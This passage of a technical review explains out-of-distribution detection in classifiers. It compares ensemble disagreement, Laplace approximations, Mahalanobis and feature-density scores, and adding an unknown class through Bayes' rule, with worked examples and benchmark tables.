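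A more flexible model behaves very differently. Suppose the veterinary clinic sorts animals into 1 kg bins and estimates a separate probability of dog for each bin, treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The mutual information is 0.193 in an empty bin and roughly 1/(2n+6) in a bin with n animals, almost regardless of how many of them are dogs. It therefore ranks the bins by how many training animals they contain, so here the disagreement amounts to a density estimate. (This would not work for photographs, nearly all of which would fall into empty bins.)

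Neural networks lie somewhere between these extremes. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, studied them through Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and which very wide Bayesian networks approach in the limit. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. For regression, the variance that remains at a new input x after training is

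$$k(x,x)-\sum_i \beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i),$$

where the coefficients β depend on the training inputs and on x. With the common RBF kernel, k(x, x) is constant and k(x, xᵢ) falls off with distance. The sum then resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a bump on each training input and adds the bumps up, so the variance is low near the data and high elsewhere.

This resemblance does not hold for the kernel of a ReLU network. Its prior variance differs between inputs, and Henning and colleagues found no clear relation between the kernel and distance. In their two-dimensional tests, the remaining uncertainty followed the data less well than with the RBF kernel, and networks of moderate width behaved like infinitely wide ones. Whether disagreement tracks the input density therefore depends on which functions the architecture makes likely before training.

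According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), deep ensembles capture only the uncertainty from randomness in training, and miss the uncertainty from having drawn one training set and not another. In the extreme case of logistic regression, ten copies fitted to the same data normally reach the same coefficients from any starting point, so they agree perfectly even if the data set is tiny.

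### Limiting confidence far from the data

An ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 along almost any ray away from the origin. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that uncertainty about the last layer's weights can prevent this in a two-class network. The paper uses a Laplace approximation, which requires no retraining. It puts a Gaussian around the trained weights that is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.

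Let m be the mean of that Gaussian, S its covariance matrix and h the vector of features. Averaging the predictions over the weights gives approximately the log odds

$$\frac{m\cdot h}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,h^\top S\,h}}.$$

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator grows at that rate, but so does the denominator, so the log odds level off. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence in the limit is at most

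$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\|m\|/\sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}\big)},$$

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S, the variance of the weights in the direction the data determine best. Averaging does not move the boundary between the two classes, so the predicted classes stay the same.

The bound can be very close to 1. For the logistic slope in the mixture with variance 1, ten training examples give a limit of about 0.93. With 1,000 examples, the limit is within 10⁻¹¹ of 1.

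The method can make a large difference on extreme inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on noise images with their pixel values multiplied by 100. The method reduced the network's average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6% and raised the AUROC from 11.3% to 99.5%. But it also reduced average confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. They had chosen the width of the prior over weights partly to produce low confidence on noise images, which favours the method in this test.

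The theorem does not cover more than two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reached an AUROC of 100.0% for CIFAR-10 but only 9.6% for MNIST, where average confidence on the noise was still 99.9%. An approximation covering all layers reached 97.3% for MNIST. On real photographs, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN rose only slightly with the last-layer method, from 95.8% to 96.4%.

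### Why one member's entropy can mislead

Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy decomposition to show a limit on what a single softmax network can do. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with predictive entropies H₁ and H₂ and mutual informations I₁ and I₂ under some ensemble. Suppose the ensemble has clearly more epistemic uncertainty at x₁, with I₁ > I₂ + δ, while the predictive entropies are similar, with |H₁ − H₂| ≤ ε. Their Proposition 5.2 states that some members w of the ensemble must then satisfy

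$$H[y\mid x_1,w]\;<\;H[y\mid x_2,w]-(\delta-\varepsilon).$$

If δ is larger than ε, these members have lower softmax entropy at x₁, so ranking the two inputs by their softmax entropy gives the opposite order to ranking them by mutual information.

Expected entropy is predictive entropy minus mutual information, so the expected entropy at x₁ minus that at x₂ is (H₁ − H₂) − (I₁ − I₂), which is less than ε − δ. This difference is an average over the models, so for some models the entropy at x₁ minus the entropy at x₂ must also be less than ε − δ. In the two-model example, let x₁ be the input for which one model gives a probability of 99% and the other 1%, and let x₂ be the input for which both give 50%. Each model has an entropy of 0.056 at x₁ and 0.693 at x₂.

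The proposition applies only to inputs with similar predictive entropy, such as an ambiguous digit and an unfamiliar image on which the ensemble members disagree. It does not establish how many members get the order wrong. A single network may still usually have higher entropy on unfamiliar images than on clear, familiar ones.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ran them on SVHN. The distribution of softmax entropy over the SVHN images differed considerably between networks. In a smaller experiment, they trained five networks on data with one feature and a gap between −2 and 2. Inside the gap, a single network's softmax entropy could be high, low or in between. The mutual information was high only in the gap, while the predictive entropy was also high near −4 and 4, where the training labels were ambiguous.

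On standard benchmarks, however, separating out the mutual information brings little. These are their AUROCs for Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs:

| OOD images | Entropy of one network | Predictive entropy of five | Mutual information of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4 | 90.1 | 90.9 |

The ensemble is better than one network in every row, but its predictive entropy does about as well as its mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that curated datasets contain few ambiguous images, so most of the predictive entropy comes from disagreement between the ensemble's members. When they had a model choose which digits to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one, choosing by mutual information worked clearly better than choosing by predictive entropy. At separating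 ImageNet from ImageNet-O, a hard set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, an ensemble of three ResNet-50s reached an AUROC of only 55.5% with mutual information and 51.2% with predictive entropy.

### Unlimited training data

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for OOD detection. As the amount of in-distribution data grows without limit, the distribution over weights collapses and epistemic uncertainty goes to zero for every input. A classifier of cats and dogs could still receive a picture of an aeroplane, but epistemic uncertainty could not be used to tell that the picture came from outside the training distribution.

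They tested this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The last layer learned to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the distribution over its weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of a network with a single set of weights. They conclude that Bayesian methods and ensembles get worse at OOD detection as in-distribution data accumulates.

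The argument is right that the two quantities differ, but it does not show that detection must get worse with more data. Return to the example with two features, where x₂ has nothing to do with the class, and fit a logistic regression with an intercept and two slopes to 1,000 inputs. The approximation for two classes gives:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Largest class probability | Input density | Mutual information |
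|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.097 | 0.001 |
| (0, 6) | 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.953 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| (1.5, 6) | 0.953 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.008 |

The mutual information separates the familiar inputs from the unfamiliar ones, which softmax confidence cannot do here. The training data include few large values of x₂, so they don't establish that the slope for x₂ is exactly zero. With a million training inputs, every value in the last column would be about a thousand times smaller, but their order and the AUROC would stay the same. The method still misses some unfamiliar inputs. At (4, 6), the mutual information is about 0.0001, below that of both familiar inputs, because all plausible slopes give the same class.

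Measurements on real networks also show that disagreement can shrink and still be useful. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble's average mutual information on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 0.457 to 0.048 when the training set grew tenfold. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that mutual information also shrinks as networks get wider, even at the same accuracy, yet the AUROC for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST rose slightly with width. Averaging can also lower the AUROC. When Kirsch grouped 24 CIFAR-10 networks into sub-ensembles and measured only the disagreement between groups, the AUROC against SVHN slowly fell as the groups got larger.

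For the last-layer experiment, Li and colleagues plot the largest probability of the averaged prediction. That score has to approach the single network's score once the weights settle, regardless of what happens to the ranking by mutual information.

The collapse also depends on the model. In the clinic with separate bins, a million animals under 20 kg would leave the uncertainty in the bin at 40 kg unchanged. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes the opposite extreme, a model that allows only two hypotheses, which differ at every input. Enough data from any region identifies the right hypothesis and removes all epistemic uncertainty everywhere, including outside the training distribution. A last layer on fixed features is closer to this extreme than a whole network is.

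The reply that disagreement remains useful in flexible models is therefore correct, but flexibility can limit generalisation. The binned model stays uncertain at 40 kg because data on light animals do not affect its predictions for heavy ones. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this trade-off is general, because the prior knowledge that helps a network generalise can also make it certain about inputs far from its data.

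### Whether the two components separate in practice

The two numbers that the decomposition produces may not measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles and Laplace approximations, and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for the expected entropy and the mutual information. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. Measures based on disagreement were often not the best at detecting corrupted images. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites evidence that aleatoric estimates detect OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones.

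de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlated estimates can be correct if the true uncertainties are correlated. They change one kind of uncertainty at a time. Retraining on less data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling some of the labels should raise only the aleatoric one.

For an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, the mutual information passed both tests. It correlated almost perfectly with the accuracy lost to smaller training sets, and its correlation with the accuracy lost to shuffled labels was only 0.015. The expected entropy failed because it had a correlation of about 0.95 with the effect of training-set size. This makes sense, since a network trained on little data may spread its probability across several labels when more data would settle which is right.

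Pretraining changed the result. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same ImageNet weights on CIFAR-10, the mutual information was very small and each estimate responded strongly to the wrong kind of change. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks for ImageNet, which may explain part of the disagreement. Toure and Stephens likewise found worse separation with pretrained networks, and reported that how a method approximates the distribution over weights matters at least as much as the formula applied afterwards. The favourable result for training from scratch may not carry over to many developers' classifiers, because they now start from pretrained networks.

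*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats mutual information as a possibly very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove. One response is to train the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and trains the epistemic one on prediction error and the aleatoric one on disagreement over labels. This greatly reduces the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks, but the epistemic target is still prediction error rather than input density.

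Mucsányi and colleagues got a rank correlation of only 0.15 between estimates of ambiguity and unfamiliarity by taking them from different sources. They estimated ambiguity with an ordinary softmax classifier and unfamiliarity with the distance from an input's features to those of the training classes.

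## Fitting a density beside the classifier

A developer can keep the softmax layer for class probabilities and fit a second model to estimate how familiar an input is. Fitting a density to photographs pixel by pixel is hard, so most methods of this kind use the classifier's own features, usually the few hundred or few thousand numbers that feed its last layer. A density over these numbers is a **feature density**. The basic procedure has four steps:

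1. Train the classifier in the usual way, with cross-entropy.
2. Run every training input through it once and record the feature vector z.
3. For each class k, compute its share of the training inputs, $\pi_k$, and the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of its feature vectors.
4. For a new input, read the class probabilities from softmax and compute the feature density

$$q(z)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

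The density should be checked first. If it is low, the input is unfamiliar and the class probabilities should be given little trust. If it is high, the entropy of the softmax output indicates whether the input is ambiguous or clear. In the earlier two-feature example, if the network passes both x₁ and x₂ to its last layer, softmax separates x₁ = 0 from x₁ = 1.5 and the density separates x₂ = 0 from x₂ = 6, so together they sort all four inputs correctly.

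### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used a simpler version with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. Their score is minus the squared **Mahalanobis distance** to the nearest class mean:

$$-\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

This distance counts standard deviations and allows for correlations between features. Suppose weight and body length have a correlation of 0.9 among dogs. A dog two standard deviations above average in both has a squared distance of 4.2. A dog two standard deviations above average in weight and two below in length has a squared distance of 80, although each of its measurements on its own is no more unusual than the first dog's.

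With a shared Σ, the log density of each class is a constant minus half its squared distance. The score is therefore a stand-in for the log density of the mixture. With ten equally common classes, using only the nearest one underestimates the log density by at most log 10, or 2.3. (The Gaussian score of Morteza and Li sums over all the classes instead.)

Lee and colleagues argue that the features might be Gaussian because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance have a softmax of linear functions as their posterior, which is also the form of the network's last layer. But a posterior of this form does not imply Gaussian classes. It is compatible with any density over the features, for the same reason that a class posterior is compatible with any input density. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as softmax. This tests the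 classes' relative positions, so a mixture could classify accurately even if its density were badly wrong.

The better evidence is how well the score detects OOD inputs. These are the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.92 | 45.49 |
| With adjusted inputs | 98.30 | 7.74 |
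| With several layers | 98.37 | 8.55 |
| With both | 99.14 | 3.58 |

"Adjusted inputs" means slightly changing every pixel before computing the score, in the direction that moves the features closer to the nearest class. "Several layers" means measuring the distance at different depths of the network and combining the results using weights from a logistic regression fitted to validation samples. Either addition improves the AUROC more than switching from softmax to plain Mahalanobis distance does. Mukhoti and colleagues object that these results needed OOD examples for tuning, although Lee and colleagues report that tuning on in-distribution data alone also works.

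### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues use neither addition. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), follows the four-step procedure with a separate covariance matrix for each class and constrains the network during training. It needs only one network and one pass per input, and it needs no OOD examples.

They first tested it on Dirty-MNIST, which contains equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous digits, with the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs. Three networks had similar calibration but very different feature densities:

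| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| VGG-16 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-18 with the constraint | 83.0 | 99.9 |

Softmax entropy does about equally well in all three, because the ambiguous digits and much of the clothing get high entropy. The performance of feature density ranges from worse than entropy's to nearly perfect, so a good classifier does not guarantee a useful feature density.

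With Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using feature density instead of softmax entropy raised the AUROC against SVHN from 94.44% to 97.86%. Against CIFAR-100 it rose from 89.39% to 91.34%, and against Tiny-ImageNet from 88.42% to 91.07%. Feature density performed about as well as the ensemble of five networks in the previous section, with roughly a fifth of the compute.

The source of the gain is less clear for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Against SVHN, entropy from an ordinary network reached an AUROC of 77.42%, and density from a constrained network reached 87.53%. But the constraint alone raised the AUROC of entropy to 85.37%, so density added only about two points within the constrained network. In the ordinary network, density added ten points against SVHN but did worse than entropy against Tiny-ImageNet (78.13% compared with 81.53%).

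ImageNet-O is much harder. In the 2021 preprint, Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 50.65% for the softmax entropy of a ResNet-50 and 59.44% for its feature density. The version published in 2023 gives 51.42% and 71.29%. The AUROC for the mutual information of three networks also rose between versions, from 55.5% to 62.4%. Feature density is the best of the three in both versions, but even at 71% the scores of the two groups of images overlap a lot.

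Separate covariance matrices usually help. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Mukhoti and colleagues found that a shared matrix lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 91.34% to 82.90%, but raised it slightly against SVHN, from 97.86% to 98.41%.

Distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones matters most in active learning, where a model chooses which examples someone should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits, added five at a time and retrained after each addition. When all the available digits were clean, choosing by softmax entropy took 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and choosing by low feature density took 160. When there were 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one, accuracy peaked at about 50% when choosing by softmax entropy, but reached 70% with 240 labels when choosing by low feature density.

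An ambiguous digit's entropy stays high no matter how many similar digits are in the training set, so selecting examples to label by entropy keeps picking such digits. The feature density around them rises once the training set contains a few. In a separate check, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. The density of the test digits rose with the amount of training data, while their softmax entropy stayed about the same.

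They also applied DDU to image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Softmax entropy was high along the edges of objects, where the correct class is often unclear. In one image, the network misclassified a large patch. Feature density was low across the whole patch, while entropy was high only at its edges. DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three networks.

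### Why one mixture should not do both jobs

The fitted mixture also gives class probabilities, through Bayes' rule, so the softmax layer might seem redundant. Mukhoti and colleagues keep it because, as mentioned earlier, the best mixture for the labels is generally not the best one for the density. On their artificial data with two features and 4% wrong labels, they measured a label loss, $-\log q(y\mid z)$, and a density loss, $-\log q(z)$, which add up to the loss for the joint distribution:

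| Loss minimised by the fit | Label loss | Density loss |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss | 0.1794 | 5.2995 |
| Sum of the two | 0.2165 | 4.7580 |
| Density loss | n/a | 4.7073 |

The last fit ignores the labels, so its components need not correspond to classes and it has no label loss.

The label-only fit has a density loss 0.59 above the best one, and its components do not cover the data well. The label loss depends on the mixture only through its class posterior, and with the shared covariance used in this fit, many mixtures have the same posterior, as shown earlier. With two features, five parameters can change without affecting the label loss. Training on labels gives no gradient along those directions, so where the components end up depends on the starting values and the optimiser.

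The density loss can get much worse than it did here. For example, if the data come from the one-feature mixture with means of −1 and 1, a variance of 1 and equal priors, moving the model's means to 3 and 5 and adjusting its priors as before raises the density loss by 11.3 without changing the label loss.

Training on both losses together puts the components on the data but worsens the class probabilities. The mixture can represent uncertainty between two classes only if their components overlap, which spreads the density more widely than the data. Tighter components describe the features better but make the class probabilities too extreme. At the joint optimum, the gradients of the two losses are equal and opposite, so unless both are zero, a small step that reduces one loss increases the other.

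This conflict depends on the mixture being wrong. In the artificial data, mislabelling puts a few points from the other clusters into each class, so a single Gaussian cannot describe the class. If every class were exactly Gaussian and the data unlimited, the true mixture would minimise all three losses. Real features are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian within each class, and keeping the softmax layer has no drawback.

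### Density as the strength of evidence

The Posterior Network of Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) instead uses the feature density to adjust the class probabilities. It fits a flexible density to the features of each class and multiplies it by the number of training examples in that class, $N_k$. It treats the result as a number of observations, to which it adds one imaginary observation per class:

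$$p(k\mid z)=\frac{1+N_k\,q(z\mid k)}{K+\sum_j N_j\,q(z\mid j)}.$$

The formula gives nearly the ordinary posterior where the density is high, because the imaginary observations hardly matter there, but they dominate where the density is low and every class gets a probability near 1/K. Applied directly to the weights of 500 cats and 500 dogs in the clinic, the formula gives a 98% probability of dog at 10 kg. At 25 kg it gives 50%, although the exact posterior is practically 100%.

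But a density has units, unlike a number of observations. If the weights are in grams instead of kilograms, the densities are a thousand times smaller and the probability of dog at 10 kg falls to 52%. In a Posterior Network, the scale of the learned features has the same effect as the choice of units, so the strength of the evidence depends on a scale set by training.

### Inputs that share features

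A feature density is the density of z, and very different inputs can have the same z. In the example with two features, x₁ alone is enough for a perfect classifier. A network that keeps only x₁ has a feature density of 0.185 at both (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 6), although the input density is 66 million times higher at the first. A better density model would not help, because the network has discarded x₂.

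When a network maps OOD inputs to the same region as training inputs, researchers call it **feature collapse**. Mukhoti and colleagues blame it for the poor densities of LeNet and VGG-16 on Dirty-MNIST. To prevent it, they want distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\;K_U\,d(x_1,x_2).$$

Here f is the part of the network that computes the features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs from getting the same features. The upper bound keeps a small change in the input from changing the features a lot, which would hurt generalisation.

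Residual connections and spectral normalisation together limit how much a network can shrink or stretch distances between inputs. A residual layer adds its input h to a learned function g(h), and spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches them by at most a factor c below 1, then by the triangle inequality the whole layer multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, ten layers can multiply a distance by anything from about 0.001 to 58, so even a strict constraint allows a lot of distortion.

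The networks in these experiments do not meet the strict constraint. For Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a limit of 3 for each convolutional layer, but the lower bound no longer follows when the limit is above 1. Also, no continuous function that maps 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features can satisfy the lower bound for all pairs of images, because it must give some different images identical features.

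The constraint is therefore better seen as a way to make collapse less common, and most of the benefit may come from the residual connections. Without spectral normalisation, the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet's feature density still had an AUROC of 96.08% against SVHN. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, reached 89.25% without spectral normalisation and 89.62% with it. VGG-16 is also a less accurate classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the connections. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that training with center loss, an extra term that pulls the features of each class towards a single point, hurts OOD detection.

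### How much the features can reveal

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error in feature-based detection comes from the features themselves. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet and each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to tell in-distribution features from OOD ones. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector would not have. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate held-out images. With features from the largest model they tested, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points below 100%.

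They go too far in describing this shortfall as irreducible for any feature-based method, because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. Still, a method that has not seen the OOD data will usually do worse than the oracle, which has.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, Mahalanobis distance may not give it enough weight. Li and colleagues used OOD examples to find the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for each dataset. Measuring the distance in only those directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset worked poorly for others. With one of the networks, choosing them for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and the photographs of plants and animals. Someone who does not know what kind of OOD input to expect cannot choose the best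 directions in advance.

In an extreme case from a small experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 was tested on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Adding softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance helped some models on textures, but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on the plants and animals. This is unsurprising, since softmax computes its probabilities from the same features.

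### Mahalanobis methods in 2025 and 2026

Plain Mahalanobis distance works very well with some networks and badly with others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace much of this difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In 1,024 dimensions, the vectors of a Gaussian class should all have nearly the same length. For a standard normal, the average length is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In networks where the method did badly, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and the classes had clearly different covariances.

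Short feature vectors tended to get small Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector could accept them as in-distribution. Of 17 simple artificial image types, plain Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 with a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-trained vision transformer.

Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. This removed all of those three networks' failures on the artificial images. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Softmax confidence averaged 52.7%. Three models got worse, and two of these already had feature vectors of fairly uniform length.

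In another experiment, Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. Detection steadily improved, even though the mixture described the training features less and less well. The previous result suggests that a better Gaussian fit improves detection. The two results are compatible if detection depends on how much weight the distance gives to the directions in which OOD inputs differ. A better fit to the training features can increase or decrease those weights.

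Müller and Hein also report that nobody has succeeded in using full Gaussian mixtures to detect OOD inputs with existing ImageNet-scale classifiers. One likely obstacle is the lack of data per class. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has no inverse. Sharing one matrix across classes avoids this by pooling more than a million images.

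Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, build on the normalised version. A training image is usually close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, so its squared distances to the classes vary a lot. OOD images tend to have less variation. Kim and Yoon add the variance of these distances to the score. Their ImageNet results are averages over three networks, and their CIFAR results come from a ResNet-18:

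| Score | AUROC, ImageNet | FPR95, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.75 | 66.41 | 89.94 | 78.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.24 | 62.86 | 88.12 | 66.85 |
| With normalised features | 87.75 | 47.42 | 90.80 | 82.75 |
| With variance added | 88.64 | 44.74 | 91.12 | 83.80 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance has a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on all three datasets, so the advantage that Lee and colleagues found in 2018 does not hold in general. The newer versions beat softmax confidence everywhere, but the best one still accepts about 45% of OOD images on ImageNet. Some methods that modify the activations or rescale the logits do slightly better, but only on ResNet-50, and several of them do much worse on the other two networks.

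The variance term also makes the score less like a density. If all other classes are far away, two images at the same distance from the nearest class have nearly the same density under the fitted Gaussians, but the new score can rank one well above the other. Kim and Yoon choose the term's weight using validation data that include OOD images. The improvement comes from a pattern in how classifiers arrange their features and does not require a more accurate density.

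Distance to the nearest training examples is an alternative that does not assume Gaussian classes. *COMBOOD* (2026) finds that nearest-neighbour distance beats Mahalanobis distance for both similar and very different OOD images. In Kim and Yoon's results, it also beats plain Mahalanobis distance, but normalised Mahalanobis distance does better than both on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Across the 44 models of Müller and Hein, even plain Mahalanobis distance has a lower average FPR95 than nearest-neighbour distance, at 42.5% against 48.9%, so the ranking depends on the networks compared.

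*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested classifiers of brain recordings on altered signals. When the alteration was resampling, shuffling the channels or changing the reference electrode, Mahalanobis distance detected these changes better than scores based on the network's predictions. Softmax confidence can miss shuffled channels because a classifier may still assign a confident label to a recording whose electrodes are in the wrong order.

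## When the true class may be missing from the list

A classifier of cats and dogs gives the probability that a picture shows a dog, assuming that it shows one of the two. That assumption is false for a picture of an aeroplane. A feature density can flag the picture as unusual, but a density is not the probability that the assumption is false. To calculate that probability, one has to add "neither" to the list of classes.

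### Adding an unknown class

Let ε be the prior probability that an input belongs to none of the listed classes, and let u(x) be the density of such inputs. The listed classes together have a prior of 1 − ε, and their inputs have the density p(x), as before. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{\varepsilon\,u(x)}{\varepsilon\,u(x)+(1-\varepsilon)\,p(x)}.$$

The new probability of a listed class k is its old posterior times the probability that the input belongs to the list at all:

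$$P(k\mid x)=\big[1-P(\text{unknown}\mid x)\big]\,p(k\mid x).$$

Adding an unknown class doesn't change the ratios between the listed classes' posteriors. But p(x), the input density under the listed classes, now affects the result because it cancels only when those classes are compared with each other. If every listed class had a density a thousand times lower at x, the posteriors calculated without the unknown class would stay the same, but the unknown class's odds against each listed class would be a thousand times higher.

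The three mixtures with the posterior 1/(1+exp(−2x)) show how much this matters. Take x = 4, set ε to 0.01, and let the unknown inputs be uniform over a range of 100, so that u is 0.01:

| Variance of each class | Input density at x = 4 | Positive class, known classes only | Unknown class | Positive class, unknown included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0998 | 99.97% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.0022 | 99.97% | 4.4% | 95.6% |
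| 0.25 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.97% | almost 100% | about 2 in a billion |

In the middle row, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the unknown class and 0.99 × 0.0022 ≈ 0.0022 for the two known classes together.

### How much depends on ε and u

The formula is simpler as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{unknown}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{unknown}\mid x)}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}.$$

For the mixture with variance 1, the probability of "unknown" at x = 4 varies a great deal with both choices:

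| ε | Uniform over a range of 1,000 | Range of 100 | Range of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 4.4% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 33% | 83% |

The same nine choices put the probability of "unknown" at no more than 10% for the mixture with variance 4, and at least 99.9999% for the one with variance 0.25. With u at 0.01, ε would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to bring that probability down to 50% in the variance-0.25 mixture. Rough guesses are therefore good enough when the input density is very high or very low, but at intermediate densities the answer depends mostly on the guesses. Guessing u gets harder with more features, since with ten features, doubling the assumed range of each one divides u by 1,024.

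The shape of u matters too. Li and colleagues point out that the probability of being OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. (Unlike p(x), the ratio has no units.) In one of their examples, the in-distribution and OOD data are both Gaussian with variance 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. The in-distribution density is 0.0044 at both −3 and 3, but if 1% of inputs are OOD, the probability of being OOD is 36% at 3 and about 3 in a million at −3.

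A high input density does not rule out an unknown class either. Suppose that 1% of the patients at the veterinary clinic are badgers, which average 10 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Even with this accurate description of badgers, the probability that a 10 kg patient is a badger is only about 4%, because so many dogs weigh the same. If we replace the badger density with a uniform density from 0 to 100 kg, the probability drops to 0.1%.

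### A neglected hypothesis

The same structure appears whenever someone uses data to compare a fixed list of hypotheses. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example from quality control in *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. A box of widgets comes from either a bad batch, in which one widget in three is defective (hypothesis A), or a better one, in which one in six is defective (hypothesis B). The prior probability of B is ten times that of A.

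Every defective widget doubles the odds of A against B. If all 50 widgets tested are defective, the odds reach about 10¹⁴ to 1 in favour of A. Yet a batch that is one-third defective would produce such a run with probability about 10⁻²⁴. Most people would conclude that neither hypothesis was right.

Jaynes therefore adds hypothesis C, that the machine has broken down and 99% of its widgets are defective, with a prior probability of one in a million. These are the results after a run of defective widgets:

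| Defective widgets in a row | A, without C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 76.2% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 92.8% | 90.9% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 62.6% | 0.6% | 36.8% |
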